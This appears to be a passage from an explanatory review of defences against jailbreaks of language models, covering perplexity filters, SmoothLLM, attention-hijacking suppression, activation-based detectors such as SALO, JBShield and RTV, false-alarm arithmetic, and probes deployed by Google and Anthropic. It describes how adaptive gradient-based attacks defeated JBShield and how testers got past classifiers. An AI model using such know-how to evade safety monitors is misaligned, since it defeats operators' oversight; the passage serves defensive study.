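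Random perturbation relies instead on a suffix failing when its tokens change. SmoothLLM, the best-known defence of this kind, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses to them. The model can usually still understand an ordinary request with a few typing errors. But if a suffix needs all of its 20 tokens and each has a 10% chance of changing, it stays intact in only 12% of the copies.

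*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* tested the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM on Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The perplexity filter caught every GCG prompt on all three models. SmoothLLM caught 94.6% on Qwen, 55.8% on Mistral and 80.6% on Llama.

The perplexity filter did much worse on AutoDAN, which produces readable prompts. It caught 67.2% of these on Llama, 32.8% on Qwen and none on Mistral. It also caught at most 1.5% of plain harmful requests, because it detects strange text rather than harm. Derya and Sunar point out that an attacker who knows about the filter can therefore search for a readable prompt.

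### Weakening the suffix's hold on attention

In attention hijacking, an adversarial suffix supplies most of the attention output at the chat-template tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues designed a defence against this called hijacking suppression, which requires no training and can be applied without detecting or locating a suffix.

It considers every contribution that an attention head carries from a token in the user's message to a chat-template token. With 40 tokens in the message, 5 in the template and 1,024 heads, there would be 204,800 of these. The method picks the 1% with the highest attention scores and shrinks each to a tenth of its size:

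$$Y'_{i\leftarrow j}=0.1\;a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O .$$

The team tested the defence on 1,500 prompts with GCG suffixes of varying strength. About 60% of the prompts jailbroke each undefended model. The table also shows scores on two tests of usefulness, AlpacaEval and MMLU.

| Model | GCG success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
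| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

No model lost more than 2.2 points on either usefulness test. The wording of the answers changed more than the scores did. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the defended models' AlpacaEval answers had an average overlap of 0.55 to 0.70 with the originals.

These results strengthen the case that hijacking helps cause the jailbreaks, because most attacks failed when the team reduced it. The attacks that still worked may have needed less hijacking, or the method may have left too much of it in place. Ben-Tov and colleagues expect that choosing contributions by something better than attention scores would improve the defence.

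The test's main weakness is that the suffixes came from searches on undefended models, so the 9% to 24% doesn't show how well the method would withstand a new search.

### Detectors that read internal activity

A GCG suffix usually leaves the model's harmfulness signal intact, so a detector that reads this signal could catch an attack even when the model doesn't refuse.

Yin and colleagues built such a detector without training a new network. They selected places in the model where activity differed clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. At each place, the detector measures how far a new prompt's activity is from the harmless average. It then combines the largest of these differences and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. This requires only one run of the model.

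The team evaluated the detector on ten benchmarks, each with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, using the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. The team calculated F1 separately for harmful and harmless prompts, averaged the two, and weighted each benchmark by its size. On Llama-3 8B, the detector scored 0.888, slightly better than WildGuard (0.880) and Qwen3Guard (0.877), two language models trained to classify prompts, and much better than Llama Guard 3 (0.599).

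The detector scored lower on every other model, from 0.752 on Llama-2 7B to 0.860 on Qwen 7B. On HarmBench's adversarial prompts, it was less accurate for Llama-2 than checking whether the model refused (0.797 against 0.832). The benchmarks also mix many kinds of attack, so the overall scores don't show how well the detector handles GCG suffixes.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* takes a similar approach but trains a small network, SALO, to recognise the pattern of activity that leads to a refusal. SALO reads the residual stream at every token and across several neighbouring layers. Its training set of about 5,500 prompts included ordinary harmful requests but no known jailbreaks.

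| Detector | GCG prompts caught: Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral 7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 71.0% | 64.2% |
| SALO | 88.3% | 96.5% | 85.4% |

SALO detected GCG attacks better than the linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal values, but it did not beat the perplexity filter. Its advantage over the filter is that it detects a wider range of attacks. It also caught at least 98.8% of AutoDAN prompts and 98.8% of prefilling attacks on every model.

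SALO keeps the strongest response anywhere in the prompt. Replacing this with an average over all positions cut detection of AutoDAN on Llama-3.1-8B from 100% to zero, and detection of GCG from 85.4% to 75.4%. The signal apparently occupies only a few positions, so averaging over a long prompt dilutes it.

The detection rates in the table count all attack prompts, including those that would have failed anyway. On the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, only 11.7% of GCG prompts succeeded, and SALO missed 14.6%. If the two figures cover the same prompts, SALO could have caught anywhere from none to all of the successful attacks. A more useful measure would be the share of successful attacks that a detector catches.

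SALO also depends on the model recognising that a request is harmful. Its developers warn that it may miss encoded requests that the model fails to decode, and recommend combining it with other filters.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Good results on existing attacks can disappear when an attacker takes the detector into account. The clearest example is JBShield, which compares a prompt's internal state with two directions. The toxic direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the jailbreak direction separates jailbreaks from the plain harmful requests they contain. With similarity scores s and thresholds T, JBShield raises an alarm if

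$$s_{\text{toxic}}\ge T_{\text{toxic}}\quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{jailbreak}}\ge T_{\text{jailbreak}} .$$

JBShield computes each score at the last token of the prompt and at a single layer. The defender needs about 30 examples of each type of attack to set the jailbreak direction. A second component strengthens the toxic signal and weakens the jailbreak signal inside the model when JBShield detects them.

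JBShield's developers reported that GCG-based attacks never succeeded against it on Llama-3 8B, even when adapted to the defence. Derya and Sunar's stronger adaptive attack on the same model succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% of the time in the best one. With JBShield's second component in use, the attack still succeeded 23.5% to 30.7% of the time.

These rates leave out the prompts for which the search found no suffix. Counting all 100 prompts in each configuration lowers the average from 46.2% to about 43%. The attack still succeeded 43.6% to 64.1% of the time after JBShield was recalibrated with 10 to 50 examples. Yet JBShield identified ordinary GCG prompts with 98% accuracy in the same study, so testing it only on existing suffixes would have made it look almost perfect.

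Derya and Sunar proposed a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the residual stream aligns with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It then calculates how far these numbers, f, lie from those of typical harmless prompts and from those of typical harmful ones, and keeps the smaller distance:

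$$d(f)=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)} .$$

Here μ is a group's average and Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary and move together within the group. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which is large for an unusual combination of numbers even if each number is normal by itself. Suppose two numbers average 0, vary by about 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. The point (1, 1) lies about 1.0 from the centre, while (1, −1) lies about 4.5 away, because the two numbers rarely move in opposite directions.

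RTV flags prompts that resemble neither group, so a plain harmful request usually passes and the model itself has to refuse it. The detector needs no examples of jailbreaks. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had defeated JBShield. At 1% false alarms, it caught 81.1% of them.

RTV was less accurate than JBShield on some older attacks, with 88% versus 98% on ordinary GCG prompts and 58% versus 77% on PAIR prompts. Derya and Sunar suggest that PAIR's fluent rewordings produce internal activity close to that of harmless prompts.

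They also tested RTV against attacks designed with full knowledge of it. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute this to the attacker's conflicting goals, since the suffix has to weaken refusal while keeping the alignment with the refusal direction close to that of a harmless prompt.

The 7% should be treated cautiously. Derya and Sunar designed the defence and also chose the attacks used to test it, as JBShield's developers had done when they reported 0%. Most of the searches used nearly all their allowed steps, so longer searches might succeed more often. RTV has been tried only on Llama-3 8B.

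SALO's developers also tested it against an adaptive attack. SALO still caught 84.3% of the prompts, and the attack succeeded 7% of the time. When a prompt evaded detection, the model usually answered something other than the original request. The developers conclude that an attacker can't remove the signal without removing the harmful meaning, but one attack on a subset of AdvBench is limited evidence for such a general claim.

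| Defence | Existing GCG prompts | Adaptive attack success | Who ran the adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | 98% accuracy | 0% | Its developers |
| JBShield | 98% accuracy | 46.2% on average | Derya and Sunar |
| RTV | 88% accuracy | 7% at most | Its developers |
| SALO | 85.4% to 96.5% caught | 7% | Its developers |

Derya and Sunar also cite earlier research in which attackers evaded several other monitors of internal activity, including some that used the Mahalanobis distance.

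### Most alarms can be false

Even a detector that attackers can't evade may be hard to use, because most requests to a chat model are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones. A detector that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 95 of those 100, along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged requests, or about 9%, would be harmful.

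In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{d\,h}{d\,h+f\,(1-h)} .$$

When harmful requests are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate increases the share of correct alarms far more than raising the detection rate does. Catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 95 would leave that share at about 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

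| Detector | Detection rate | False alarms | Correct alarms, if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| Hypothetical | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| RTV, stricter threshold | 81.1% | 1% | 8% |
| RTV, looser threshold | 100% | 5% | 2% |

Benchmarks with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts hide this problem. An F1 score of about 0.89 could come from a detector that catches 89% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones. On such a benchmark, 89% of the detector's alarms would be correct, but if only one request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

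Real traffic may produce fewer false alarms than these calculations assume. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of the suspicious-looking prompts in XSTest should flag a far smaller share of everyday questions, but measuring that share requires running the detector on them.

A detector's usefulness also depends on how the operator responds to an alarm. Blocking every flagged request at the 1% rate would reject ten harmless requests for each harmful one. If an alarm only triggers a slower, more accurate check, the same detector could be quite useful.

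### What companies have deployed

Google and Anthropic both described detectors of this second kind in January 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings to develop the probes it has since deployed in the public versions of Gemini.

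Because attacks are rare, the team set each probe's threshold to minimise an error score in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The team was willing to accept some false alarms on harmless questions about computer security, so each of those counted less than half as much as a missed attack.

The table compares the team's selected probe with a separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had instructions to judge each prompt.

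| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain requests for attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| The same requests with known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten to evade detection | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The known jailbreaks, which include GCG-type suffixes, made the requests easier for the probe to catch, perhaps because the added text is itself a sign of an attack. The rewritten requests were much harder to catch. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

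Attacks can also be hidden in very long prompts. A simple probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.1% of these attacks, while the selected probe, which looks for the short stretch of tokens with the strongest signal, missed 3.0%. The SALO paper reports the same weakness in averaging.

A probe needs almost no extra compute, because it reads values the model has already computed. Google's team therefore used the probe alone for the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide.

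Anthropic's system works in a similar way but checks the reply as well as the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how it guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. Testers got past it with exchanges in which each looked harmless alone, so the new version checks the two together.

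A linear probe follows every exchange, using activity from the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. The final score combines both:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

Each example used to train the probe carries one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score the reply as the model writes it, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Penalising every token equally would train the probe to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the most weight to the places where the scores indicated harm most strongly. This made the probe respond to sustained evidence instead of a single odd token.

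Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the separate classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Reading the model's internal activity therefore seems to provide information that reading the text does not.

From December 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, where it evaluated requests without affecting the replies. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used 3.5% as much computation as the earlier version.

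The 0.05% includes correct alarms, so false alarms were at most 0.05% of the traffic. The share of alarms that were correct depends on how rare the targeted requests are. With 95% detection and 0.05% false alarms, about 66% of alarms would be correct if one request in 1,000 were harmful, but only about 2% if it were one in 100,000. The rate of requests for help with such weapons may well be closer to one in 100,000.

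Anthropic also paid people to look for ways past the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that worked on more than five of eight test questions. No attack obtained detailed answers to all eight. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier version, in 695,000 attempts.

The difference between the two versions is encouraging but could be due to chance. At the earlier version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious weaknesses. If weaknesses turned up independently, a system no better than the earlier one would still have roughly a 12% chance of showing one or none. For an intermediate version without the probe, experts working outside the paid programme found attacks that worked on all the questions, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

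OpenAI's systems also work in stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier first picks out conversations about sensitive topics such as biology, and only those go on to a check that uses more compute.

Anthropic's testers attacked the system by sending it prompts, as an outside user would. They didn't compute gradients through the model and the probe, so the results don't show how well the system would withstand a gradient-based search like the ones Derya and Sunar ran against JBShield and RTV. Outsiders normally can't run such a search on a commercial model because they lack the weights. Users of an open model have the weights and can run the model without the detector.
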